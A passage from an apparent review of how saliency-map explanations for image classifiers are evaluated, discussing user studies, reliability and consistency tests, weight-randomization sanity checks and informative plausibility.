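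To test this, they cut out the regions that each method marked most strongly and calculated how similar these looked between the two classes, using a measure that approximates human judgements. Grad-CAM's regions scored 0.241 for huskies and wolves, 0.312 for leaves and 0.380 for foxes, where higher means more alike. For the foxes, all six methods scored between 0.378 and 0.410. Across tasks and methods, Utility was lower where the marked regions looked more alike.

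Colin and colleagues suggest that saliency maps may stop being useful above a certain level of similarity. One of their results counts against a fixed limit. Integrated Gradients scored 0.411 on the leaves, higher than any method on the foxes, and still helped people significantly. They also tested only three tasks, which differ in more than similarity. The fox network may have followed no rule that anyone could learn from 15 examples, even with a better explanation.

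### Predicting when a network will recognise a cat or a horse

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested 64 people with a technical background. Participants predicted whether a VGG-16 network would detect a cat in each of seven photographs and a horse in each of seven others. They could study 12 similar example images with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. The researchers paid them £8, plus £0.50 for each correct prediction to encourage effort.

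Half of the participants saw saliency maps next to the examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they were asked about. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that uses its own rules to pass relevance back through the network. Half of the participants with maps and half of those without also saw a bar chart of the network's ten highest class scores.

Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, against 55.1% for those without. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct prediction in 14. As a Utility score, it would be about 1.10, similar to most methods in the leaf task. The bar charts made no significant difference, and the maps did not make people more confident.

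The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Alqaraawi and colleagues also asked which features the network was sensitive to, and sorted the answers into features that a map could mark, such as ears or legs, and general properties, such as lighting or image quality. Features that a map could mark made up 83.9% of the answers when people had maps and 54.6% when they did not. But knowing that the network uses a horse's legs is not enough to predict whether it will detect a horse whose legs are partly hidden, because the map doesn't show how much the score would fall without them. Contrast and brightness may matter too, but they have no location to mark, and Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that maps could draw attention away from them. For missed animals, the maps usually marked very little, since they cannot show what the network failed to find.

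People also overestimated the network's accuracy. They predicted a correct result in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in only 42.9%. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4% of its correct detections but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. Guessing would give 50% for each.

In a passage about how people did with maps, the paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the errors, 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses. If those figures describe only the participants who saw maps, the success rate on correct detections works out to about 79% with or without maps, so nearly all of the benefit came from helping people predict the network's errors. This reading of the figures is a guess, and Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design does not support conclusions about separate kinds of outcome.

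### Estimating how accurate a classifier is

A person deciding whether to use a classifier may care more about how often it is right than about single images. Kares and colleagues tested whether people could estimate this from maps made by Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. The 166 participants they analysed all had a degree in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of that class the network classified correctly. They then judged which of six further photographs it would classify correctly.

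| Method | Average error in the accuracy estimate | Wrong judgements on single images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

The Grad-CAM group estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than both other groups, but on single images it significantly beat only the LIME group. These advantages were small, and no group did very well, given that random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time on single images.

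The trust and satisfaction ratings did not reflect these differences. Average satisfaction ranged only from 3.87 out of 5 for LIME to 3.98 for Grad-CAM. After the instructions and two practice trials, 96% of participants agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use the maps to evaluate a classifier. People can evidently feel that a classifier is predictable without being able to predict it well.

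The study had no group without maps, so it cannot show whether Grad-CAM helped people or the other two methods hindered them. Differences in how the maps were displayed may also have affected the results. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's photograph was faint, and Guided Backpropagation's maps had no photograph behind them, although every group also saw the original image directly above each map.

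Kares and colleagues also looked for computed properties of the maps that go with better estimates. One was stability, meaning how little a map changes when the image changes slightly. In the Grad-CAM and LIME groups, estimates were closer to the truth for classes with less stable maps. The researchers had expected the opposite, because inconsistent explanations of nearly identical images ought to confuse people. For Grad-CAM, a rise of 0.01 in the measure of instability went with estimates about three points closer. There was no significant link in the Guided Backpropagation group.

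They suggest that less stable maps let people see how the map responds to small changes. But participants never saw the map for a slightly changed version of the same image, so a coincidence seems more likely. Each method had only 12 classes, and so only 12 stability values, and the statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not for other differences between classes. If the classes with unstable maps happened to have accuracies near what people tend to guess, participants' estimates would look good whatever the maps showed.

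### The pattern across 68 studies

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies that measured how saliency maps affect people's performance on image tasks. Of the 47 that compared showing a map with showing no explanation, 55.3% reported a benefit, 70.2% no effect and 29.8% some harm. The percentages total more than 100% because one study can report different results for different conditions or measures. A study that found a small effect in one condition also counts as much as one that found a large effect throughout, so the percentages show how mixed the findings are, not how much maps help on average.

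The kind of task mattered more than the explanation method. Maps worked best when people had to find out whether a classifier relied on a bias or contained a fault. No study found consistent benefits when people had to predict the classifier's answers. Müller illustrates this with the three tasks of Colin and colleagues, which had the same instructions and differed only in what people had to understand.

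Whether the classifier was right also mattered, in opposite ways for two kinds of task:

- When people had to judge the classifier, for example by predicting its answer, maps mostly helped with its **incorrect** predictions. A map can reveal that the classifier is looking at the wrong thing in a photograph that a person finds easy.
- When people had to classify the image themselves, maps helped only with **correct** predictions. A map of a correct prediction directs them to the relevant part, while a map of an error can talk them into repeating it.

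The foxes are an exception to the first of these, because maps did not help people predict that network's errors. Müller attributes this to errors having different causes. If a classifier goes wrong because it relies on the background, the map marks the background and the viewer can see the problem. If it goes wrong because two classes look alike, the maps for its right and wrong answers may also look alike. Müller's explanation fits Colin and colleagues' account, though it partly rests on the same experiments.

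Müller's review also offers some support for the idea that people need to know what the classifier saw. In all six publications that added this information, for example by showing other images that contain the same feature, people did better than with ordinary maps. In about half of the reviewed publications, however, the user study accompanied a new technique, and researchers who introduce a technique have a reason to choose a task that suits it. The quality of the evidence is also uneven, since only 52.9% of the studies reported a statistical analysis of performance.

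### Newer studies

Several user studies from 2026 test how people react to saliency maps or whether they can read them, but not whether they can predict the classifier. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated from 1 to 5 whether a map gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people named an object from the parts of an image that a map marked, then chose the clearest of four heatmaps. Someone can name a bicycle from a visible wheel without knowing whether the classifier would do the same.

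*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) tests maps that depend on a text prompt, so the same photograph gives one map for "dog" and another for "chair". Its 200 participants did not know the prompt and had to say which object the model was focusing on. This is close to the two-object test by Selvaraju and colleagues, and it shows whether a map is class-discriminative, not whether people can predict what the model will do. *ConEx* (2026) addresses what a highlighted region represents, which saliency maps leave out. In its study, 58 people saw an image with one feature highlighted, looked for the best match among five sets of example pictures, and described each set in a word or two. This tests whether people understand the features, which they would need to do before using them to make predictions.

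The simulation studies above used convolutional networks, so their results may not apply to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and calculate how the patches relate to one another.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tests whether participants can learn to predict which of two classes an AI will choose for graphs of values over time, instead of photographs. They use heatmaps that overlap with the decisive part of the graph by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Colin and colleagues could only compare existing methods, which differ in many ways besides faithfulness. Because this experiment controls the amount of error directly, a difference in prediction between the groups would be much better evidence that faithfulness matters to users.

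## Testing reliability by asking whether explanations of errors are justified

In each trial of the reliability test, a participant sees a misclassified photograph and two maps from the same explanation method, one for the true class and one for the predicted class. The participant rates how far they agree that the maps are justified, from "strongly disagree" (1) through "neither agree nor disagree" (3) to "strongly agree" (5). Samuel and colleagues reason that a method is reliable if its explanations are justifiable even when the classifier is wrong.

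Participants give a single rating for both maps. If the true class's map looks right and the predicted class's map looks absurd, they must decide for themselves how to combine the two. A rating of 3 could mean two mediocre maps or one good map and one bad one.

### Nine scores close to neutral

| Explanation method | Reliability score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 3.38 | 1.08 |
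| FullGrad | 3.36 | 1.13 |
| Plain input gradients | 3.26 | 1.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 3.22 | 1.18 |
| IG-SG | 3.19 | 1.12 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.18 | 1.14 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation (c-EBP) | 3.15 | 1.27 |
| DeepLIFT | 3.13 | 1.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.11 | 1.16 |

All nine scores are slightly above neutral, and even the best is less than halfway to "agree". The best and worst scores differ by only 0.27 points. With about 20 to 25 responses per survey, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

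Many participants must have agreed or disagreed even where the average was neutral, because the standard deviations are all above 1. If half had chosen 2 and half 4, the standard deviation would be exactly 1. DeepLIFT's 1.67 is oddly high, since answers spread evenly across the five points would give only 1.41. Either its ratings were concentrated at the two extremes or the figure is a misprint.

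Samuel and colleagues attribute GradientSHAP's success to its use of Shapley values, and FullGrad's to its mix of fine detail and broad regions. The explanation for GradientSHAP is weak because participants could not see how a method calculated its maps, and because Integrated Gradients, a close relative of GradientSHAP, came last.

Across methods, participants also gave higher ratings for gorillas and tigers than for humpback whales, pigs and rhinoceroses. The ratings may therefore partly reflect the photograph or the mistake, rather than the explanation method.

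### Three meanings of "justified"

A participant could reasonably take "justified" to mean any of three things:

- **The map shows the cause.** It reveals what misled the classifier.
- **The mistake is excusable.** A sensible observer might have made it too.
- **The map looks sensible.** It marks the parts of the image that a person would expect it to mark.

The last of these is plausibility. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging, gives the example of a pneumonia heatmap that marks the lung areas where a radiologist would expect signs of the disease.

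Suppose a photograph shows a rhinoceros standing in deep water with its horn in plain view, and the classifier labels it "humpback whale". Two explanation methods both mark the horn in their maps for "rhinoceros". For "humpback whale", method A marks the water, while method B marks the animal's smooth grey back. A participant might give these ratings:

| Meaning of "justified" | Method A (water) | Method B (grey back) |
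|---|---|---|
| The map shows the cause | 5 | 3 |
| The mistake is excusable | 2 | 2 |
| The map looks sensible | 2 | 4 |

Someone looking for the cause of the mistake prefers method A, since the water is an obvious reason to predict "whale". Someone who expects a map to cover the animal prefers method B. Someone judging the mistake itself rates both methods equally low, because no sensible person would overlook the horn, whichever pixels the map marks.

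If a third of the participants followed each meaning, both methods would average 3, despite a real difference between them. These averages would look much like the scores in the 2021 study. Samuel and colleagues do not report how participants understood the question, so whether this happened is unknown. In a study that Müller reviewed, Leemann and colleagues (2023) asked people to evaluate an AI's classifications of food. The ambiguity of the image affected their evaluations more than the quality of the map did.

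The 2021 paper does not use one consistent meaning. It describes the test as asking whether the explanations "are justified for the misclassified image", which is closest to asking whether the maps look sensible. Its introduction says the test measured how well the explanations "highlight the misclassifications", which is closer to asking whether they show the cause. The caption of the sample question says the maps justify the misclassification, which could easily suggest that the mistake is excusable.

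Participants also could not check whether the classifier had actually responded to the water, so they were in a poor position to judge the cause. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested how well people could read the real cause from a saliency map. Fifty online workers looked at maps for pictures with captions and said whether the picture or the caption had mattered more to the network. The researchers had good evidence that the picture mattered much more. The workers were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The maps came from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two of the methods in the 2021 study.

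Some errors also have a cause that no map can mark, as with the missed animals in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues.

### The case for rewarding justified explanations

The idea that predictions that seem unreasonable can have reasonable explanations goes back at least to the Grad-CAM paper. Selvaraju and colleagues collected photographs that VGG-16 had misclassified and drew maps for both the correct class and the predicted class, the same pair that participants see in the reliability test. Some of the errors came from ambiguous photographs, such as those with more than one object.

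The argument for rewarding such explanations is that a classifier's error always has a cause, and a developer needs to find it. If a classifier labels a photograph of a rhinoceros "humpback whale", the error is baffling until a saliency map highlights the water. The developer can then add pictures of wading rhinoceroses to the training data, much as Selvaraju and colleagues added pictures of male nurses and female doctors. A method whose explanations make sense only when the classifier is right would not help when the developer needs it most. It might only be outlining the main object, which tends to look like a good explanation whenever the classifier names that object correctly.

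This argument supports rewarding maps for showing the cause, but not for looking sensible. In the rhinoceros example, a map that does one does not do the other.

*There is More to Attention* (2025) goes further, arguing that measures of plausibility, or how sensible a map looks, should take precedence over other criteria because people interpret the maps. The paper calculates plausibility by comparing each map with a record of where people looked in the same image. This standard seems wrong for a misclassified photograph. People would mostly look at the rhinoceros's head and horn, so a map that matched their gaze would hide the role of the water.

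### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

The argument against rewarding justified explanations of errors is that people often use a saliency map to decide whether to believe an answer, so a convincing map for a wrong answer makes them more likely to accept it.

Kim and colleagues measured how often this happens in HIVE's agreement task, which shows people one prediction at a time. Participants saw a photograph and the explanation for the classifier's prediction, but not the name of the predicted class, and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The table shows how often they thought it was more likely correct than not.

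| Method and images | Believed when correct | Believed when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 points |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 points |

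On average, participants believed 60% of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that people given an explanation tend to believe the prediction is correct. As in the four-way choice, participants' answers were almost unrelated to computed measures of how well the Grad-CAM maps located the object.

Kim and colleagues did not include a comparison group without explanations because, with the class names hidden, it would have had no relevant information. But people often lean towards "yes" when they are unsure, so the 60% does not show how much of the belief came from the explanations. The last column is better evidence because a general tendency to say yes would raise both percentages. The small differences for Grad-CAM on birds and BagNet on ImageNet mean that those explanations barely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

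*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) did include a group without explanations. Its 320 participants from the general public saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score, and decided whether the label was correct. One experiment used ImageNet photographs, and the other used 120 breeds of dog, which most people find much harder to tell apart. Each person answered five practice questions with feedback and then 40 test questions, ten of which were attention checks. Before each test question, they read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three examples of it.

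Participants in the other groups also saw one kind of explanation:

- a Grad-CAM map;
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the set of pixels that gives the class its highest score;
- a map of the main object in the picture, made by a separate program that ignored the classifier;
- three training photographs of the predicted class that the classifier's features rated as most similar to the image.

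The researchers had also planned to test plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but dropped them after a pilot because the maps were too noisy to be useful. Yet participants in the 2021 reliability test gave GradientSHAP the highest score and plain gradients the third-highest.

The next table shows how often participants accepted the classifier's label. The rates are calculated from the accuracy figures that Nguyen and colleagues report for ordinary photographs.

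| Explanation shown | ImageNet, correct labels | ImageNet, wrong labels | Dogs, correct labels | Dogs, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 39.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Main object | 83.8% | 39.6% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
| Similar photographs | 89.3% | 36.7% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

On ImageNet, the maps barely changed how often people accepted a wrong label. On dog images, extremal perturbation maps raised the acceptance rate by about nine percentage points for wrong labels but only four for correct ones. Grad-CAM raised both rates by two or three points. Across all the dog images, including some that the researchers had subtly altered to fool the classifier, people who saw extremal perturbation maps were correct 56.7% of the time, significantly less often than people who saw no explanation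 (61.7%). People who saw Grad-CAM maps were correct 60.6% of the time, which was not significantly different from either group.

Participants were most likely to accept the classifier's errors when it was confident. When it mislabelled a dog with at least 80% confidence, they accepted the wrong breed 74.1% of the time without a saliency map, 80.4% with Grad-CAM and 84.8% with extremal perturbation. Each figure comes from only about 100 judgements, so the differences are uncertain.

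Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often mark the main object whether or not the classifier is right. With dogs, the maps often marked a large part of the body without isolating a feature that distinguishes the breeds. This would explain why the maps did more harm with dogs. On ImageNet, people can usually recognise the object, so they don't accept the label "lorikeet" for a bee-eater just because the map marks the bird neatly. When they can't tell two dog breeds apart, they have to rely mostly on the map and the confidence score.

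Showing people similar photographs instead of saliency maps caused much the same problem with dog images, so the problem is not limited to saliency maps. Expertise did not clearly remove it either. In a small follow-up on ImageNet, five machine-learning researchers using Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the general public using the same kind of map.

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) found some evidence in the other direction. In the study, people predicted how a classifier would label ImageNet photographs. People tend to assume that the classifier will label images as they would, and saliency maps weakened this assumption. Participants who saw the maps were better at predicting the classifier's errors but worse at predicting its correct answers.

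The maps in that study made people more doubtful of the classifier in general, whereas the maps in the dog experiment made them more accepting. This is probably because the participants differed in what they already knew. People who recognise the object can notice when the map marks something strange, but people who don't are likely to take a tidy map as support for the label. In both cases, the maps moved people's answers in the same direction for right and wrong predictions. They changed how much people trusted the classifier overall, which is of limited use for deciding which predictions to trust.

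### Informative plausibility

A map would help with that decision if it looked sensible when the classifier was right and odd when it was wrong. *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li et al., 2022) calls this informative plausibility and makes it one of five requirements for explanations used by doctors. It comes after truthfulness, the paper's term for faithfulness. The paper warns that developers who choose a method only because its maps look plausible may end up with one that makes wrong predictions look right.

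The reliability test cannot measure informative plausibility, because it includes no correctly classified images. A method's score of 3.4 on errors would be encouraging if its maps for correct answers averaged 4.5, since users would have a warning sign. If those maps also averaged 3.4, the ratings would give no warning at all. For someone deciding whether to accept an answer, the important quantity is the difference:

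$$D = \bar r_{\text{correct}} - \bar r_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average rating of how sensible the maps look. A higher reliability score makes this difference smaller unless the ratings for correct answers rise as well.

Jin and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods for informative plausibility on brain scans, which a network sorted into higher-grade and lower-grade tumours, and 12 of them on knee scans, which another network checked for a torn meniscus. Both kinds of scan consist of several images of the same body part, called modalities, which show different features. To avoid asking doctors to rate thousands of maps, the researchers calculated a plausibility score:

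$$\text{MSFI} = \frac{\sum_m \varphi_m\, p_m}{\sum_m \varphi_m}$$

Here $p_m$ is the share of the map's total brightness in modality $m$ that falls inside the region marked by a human annotator, and $\varphi_m$ is the importance of that modality to the network's performance. Suppose one modality has importance 1 and 80% of its brightness inside the marked region, and another has importance 0.5 and 20% inside. The score is then $(0.8 + 0.1)/1.5 = 0.6$. In a separate study with neurosurgeons, the score correlated at 0.59 with the doctors' average ratings, so it is only a rough substitute for them.

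For the brain scans, six of the 16 methods had significantly higher plausibility scores when the network was right. Occlusion had the biggest difference, with a median of 0.55 for correct predictions and 0.24 for wrong ones. GradientSHAP's medians were 0.78 and 0.70, and SmoothGrad's were both 0.39. Part of the difference came from tumour grade, because maps for higher-grade tumours generally scored higher. When the researchers looked at each predicted grade separately, only occlusion and a similar method, feature ablation, still showed a significant difference, and only for higher-grade tumours. No method showed a significant difference for the knee scans.

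Jin and colleagues conclude that all the methods failed, because even the best methods' scores for right and wrong predictions largely overlapped. That standard is fair for a doctor judging a single scan, though occlusion's result suggests that informative plausibility is achievable. They also found that, for the brain scans, more plausible maps went with higher predicted probabilities, which a doctor can read directly from the network's output without interpreting a map.

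Informative plausibility also depends on the classifier. Suppose a network uses the muzzle to tell two dog breeds apart, as a person might, and picks the wrong breed. A faithful map has to mark the muzzle, so it will look sensible even though the answer is wrong. A method could make the map look odd only by misrepresenting the network. A faithful map can therefore help people notice errors that come from strange evidence, such as the water around the rhinoceros, but not errors in weighing the right evidence.

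### Debugging a classifier or deciding whether to accept its answer

Developers debugging a classifier usually know which answers are wrong. A convincing map can't make them accept an error, so they can benefit from a map that makes the error understandable. The reliability test puts participants in the same position by telling them that the image is misclassified. The main danger of such a map in debugging is that it may suggest a believable but false cause, and the developer may stop looking for the real one.

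A doctor or birdwatcher using a classifier doesn't know whether its answer is right, so a sensible-looking saliency map for a wrong answer is harmful, and a high reliability score could be a bad sign. This fits Müller's review, in which maps for wrong answers could mislead people who were classifying the image themselves.

The two uses conflict only if "justified" means that the map looks sensible. A map that shows the true cause of an error can serve both. In the rhinoceros example, the developer can see from the marked water what to fix, and the user has a reason to doubt the answer "humpback whale". A reliability test could separate the two meanings of "justified" by asking participants whether the map shows why the classifier made the mistake and, separately, whether it would persuade them that the answer was right. A good method for both uses would score high on the first question and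 low on the second.

### Other meanings of "reliability"

In psychology, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. This is a property of the ratings, whereas the reliability score is supposed to describe the explanation method. A method could score high on reliability even if participants disagreed widely or would have answered differently a week later.

Samuel and colleagues do not report how much their participants agreed. When Jin and colleagues had neurosurgeons rate heatmaps, agreement was poor. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.528, below the usual minimum of 0.667. Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement, was 0.009. Kappa may have been so much lower because it treats ratings as unordered categories, so two doctors who choose neighbouring points on the scale count as disagreeing completely.

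Medical researchers also use "reliability" in other ways. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of explanation methods in medical imaging, uses a measure of agreement between raters to compare heatmaps with clinicians' markings, which tests plausibility. The review also raises concerns about clinical reliability when small changes to an image alter its heatmap by more than 40%, which is a matter of stability.

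Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, proposed a computed test called input invariance. Suppose the first layer of a network calculates $w^T x + b$ from an image $x$. Add the same fixed pattern $m$ to every image, and change the constant $b$ to $b - w^T m$. The layer's output stays the same:

$$w^T(x + m) + (b - w^T m) = w^T x + b$$

The rest of the network therefore behaves as before, and an explanation method should produce the same map. Plain input gradients pass this test because the gradient does not change. Multiplying the gradient by the image fails because the image now contains the pattern $m$, which can show up in the map. Integrated Gradients passes if its baseline shifts with the images and fails if the baseline stays fixed. The test involves no participants and doesn't depend on whether the classifier's answer is correct, so a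 method can pass it and still explain errors with maps that people find unjustified.

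## Testing consistency by asking whether similar images get similar maps

In each trial of the consistency test, a participant sees five correctly classified photographs of one bird species, each with a saliency map from the same explanation method. The participant rates from 1 to 5 how much they agree that the maps mark the same or similar parts of the bird.

Samuel and colleagues chose birds because their poses vary little in the CUB photographs, which makes the marked parts easier to compare. They also think the test is particularly useful for fine-grained classification, presumably because two species may differ in a single detail, and a good method should mark that detail in every photograph where it matters.

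### The nine scores

| Explanation method | Consistency score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| FullGrad | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation (c-EBP) | 3.92 | 1.00 |
| GradientSHAP | 3.90 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.82 | 0.84 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.80 | 1.06 |
| Plain input gradients | 3.79 | 0.96 |
| IG-SG | 3.71 | 0.95 |
| DeepLIFT | 3.36 | 1.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 3.22 | 1.13 |

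The best and worst scores are 1.29 points apart, compared with 0.27 in the reliability test. Six of the nine methods scored between 3.71 and 3.92, so most of the spread comes from the three methods at the top and bottom of the table.

For FullGrad, 61.28% of the ratings were "strongly agree", compared with 29.6% for c-EBP, the next highest. FullGrad's other ratings must have averaged about 3.7, which means few participants could have disagreed outright.

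Samuel and colleagues attribute FullGrad's success to its mix of detail and broad regions, as they did in the reliability test. They don't explain why Grad-CAM, which came first in the predictability test, came last here. Its coarse blobs may make it hard to see which part of a small bird it marks, though c-EBP also marks broad regions and came second.

### High scores without any insight into the classifier

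Larger maps have an advantage in this test. Suppose a bird has ten parts, and a method marks nine of them, leaving out one at random each time. Any two of its maps share at least eight parts. If another method marks only two parts at random, two of its maps share none 62% of the time. Neither method uses any information about the classifier, but participants would probably call the first one very consistent.

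This could explain much of FullGrad's score. Srinivas and Fleuret describe its maps as more tightly confined to the object than those of other methods. If the maps fill the bird's outline in all five photographs, "strongly agree" is a correct answer, even if the classifier used only the beak.

A method could also trace the edges in each photograph, which would give five similar outlines for five similar birds. Or it could always mark the centre, where photographers tend to put the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that needs neither a classifier nor training data, and found that some methods produced maps strikingly similar to that output.

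Samuel and colleagues did not include a control map of this kind. If an edge detector had scored 3.8 with the same participants, the scores of most of the nine methods would be little evidence of how well they explain a classifier.

### Scrambling the network's weights

Adebayo and colleagues devised a test of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. They replace the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back towards the image, and redraw the map after each step. By the end, the network has lost everything it learned, so its map should look very different from the original.

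The researchers scrambled parts of a network trained on ImageNet and compared its saliency maps for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird. The maps from plain input gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not, however much of the network they scrambled.

In the Integrated Gradients maps, the shape of the bird was still visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map reflected this resemblance when they ignored the signs of the pixel values, but when they kept the signs, it dropped to zero almost as soon as they had scrambled the top layers.

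The reason is again that scrambling the network does not change the factor $(x_i - x_i')$ in the formula for Integrated Gradients. The map stays at zero wherever the photograph matches the baseline, so the bird can remain visible against a plain background. Five photographs of juncos could therefore still give five maps that look like juncos, and participants might rate them as consistent even though the network could no longer recognise anything.

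Scrambling also changed the maps from two other methods in the 2021 study. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes large changes in SmoothGrad's maps, although they end up looking like the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT's maps were sensitive to scrambling.

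FullGrad came out a year after Adebayo and colleagues' test, so they could not include it. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the test but support FullGrad with a mathematical argument, and their two quantitative experiments measured other things. They start from an exact breakdown of the output of a network with ReLU units:

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x)^T x + \nabla_b f(x)^T b$$

The first term is the contribution of the image $x$, and the second is the contribution of the biases $b$. The individual parts of these two terms are called the full-gradients. They respond to a change in any parameter that affects the output, whereas plain gradients may stay the same. For example, in the small network $f(x) = w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_0 x + b_0) + b_1$, changing $b_1$ changes the output but not the gradient.

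The saliency map is only an approximation of the full-gradients, as Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge:

$$S_f(x) = \psi\big(\nabla_x f(x) \odot x\big) + \sum_{l}\sum_{c} \psi\big(f^b(x)_c\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the gradient by the image pixel by pixel, and $f^b(x)_c$ is the bias contribution of channel $c$ in layer $l$. The function $\psi$ takes absolute values, rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges the result to the size of the image. If a change in the weights multiplied one channel's contribution by −3 everywhere, the full-gradients would change, but that channel would look the same after $\psi$. The argument therefore doesn't guarantee that the visible map passes the test, and only running the test on FullGrad would settle whether it does. FullGrad's first term is also multiplied by the image, as in Integrated Gradients, so some of the bird could well remain visible after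 the scrambling.

Later researchers have questioned what failing a randomization check means. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights, and that taking absolute values may have skewed some of the original results. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) similarly argues that a failure may show only that, for one combination of method and task, the network's structure is enough to produce maps that look like explanations. This is a fair defence of the methods, but it doesn't help the consistency test, because participants would see five similar maps either way.

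The result also depends on how researchers measure similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared maps for 28 images before and after completely scrambling a vision transformer. One method, RISE, hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the output. Its maps before and after scrambling had a cosine similarity of 0.999, where 1 means identical up to overall brightness. But their rank correlation was −0.076, and the brightest tenth of each map overlapped by 9.6%, about what chance would give.

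Cosine similarity is high for any two maps that are nearly uniform. Two unrelated maps with random values between 0.9 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.999. Integrated Gradients had a much lower cosine similarity of 0.628, but its brightest regions overlapped by 22.5%, more than RISE's. Participants comparing maps probably pay most attention to the brightest regions, so their consistency ratings may reflect this overlap more than cosine similarity.

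### When a faithful map has to move

The opposite problem is that an accurate method can get a low score. Suppose a classifier recognises a species by its beak or its wing pattern, whichever is clearer. If $b$ and $w$ measure how clear each one is, the class score is

$$S = \max(b, w)$$

In a photograph with $b = 5$ and $w = 2$, only the beak affects the score, so the gradient is 1 for the beak and 0 for the wing. In a second photograph, with $b = 1$ and $w = 4$, the gradients are reversed. A faithful method marks the beak in the first and the wing in the second, and participants rate it as inconsistent. They give a higher consistency rating to a method that always outlines the whole bird, although it reveals less about the classifier.

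Some variation of this kind is likely with real birds. *ConEx* used an automatic system to find named features, such as a yellow beak, in the CUB photographs. On average, the system found a species' feature in only 39% of the photographs of that species. It probably missed some features, but birds also fold their wings and turn their heads away, so a classifier that always needed the same detail would often be unable to find it.

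Maps can also vary when the classifier's reasoning does not. Srinivas and Fleuret show this for Integrated Gradients with a function of two inputs. When both inputs are above 1, the function is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$$

so $x_1$ matters three times as much as $x_2$. When both are 1 or less, the function is $x_1 + 3x_2$. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along the path from a baseline of zero, so it passes through the lower region and picks up some of its weights. For the input $(4, 4)$, it gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ the values 10 and 6. For $(1.5, 1.5)$, it gives 2.5 and 3.5, which reverses their order. The same rule applies at both points, but someone comparing the two explanations would think that the function had switched from one input to the other.

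To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know which parts the classifier actually used. FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds with five parts each, makes this possible, because they can remove a part and see how far the class score falls. *ConEx* reports a correctness score from this benchmark:

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

Here SD stands for single deletion, and $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation, for image $n$, between the importance the map gives each part and the drop in the class score when that part is deleted. A score of 0.5 therefore means an average correlation of zero. Grad-CAM scored 0.56, an average correlation of only 0.12. ConEx's own method had the best score, 0.64, an average correlation of 0.28. Neither method's maps are accurate enough to assume that a change in the marked part means the classifier is using different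 evidence.

### Four uses of the word "consistency"

Researchers use "consistency" for several properties, which differ in what changes from one map to the next:

| Property | What changes between the maps |
|---|---|
| Repeatability | Only the random numbers that the method draws |
| Stability | A small detail of the image, such as added noise |
| Consistency within a class | The whole photograph, but not the species |
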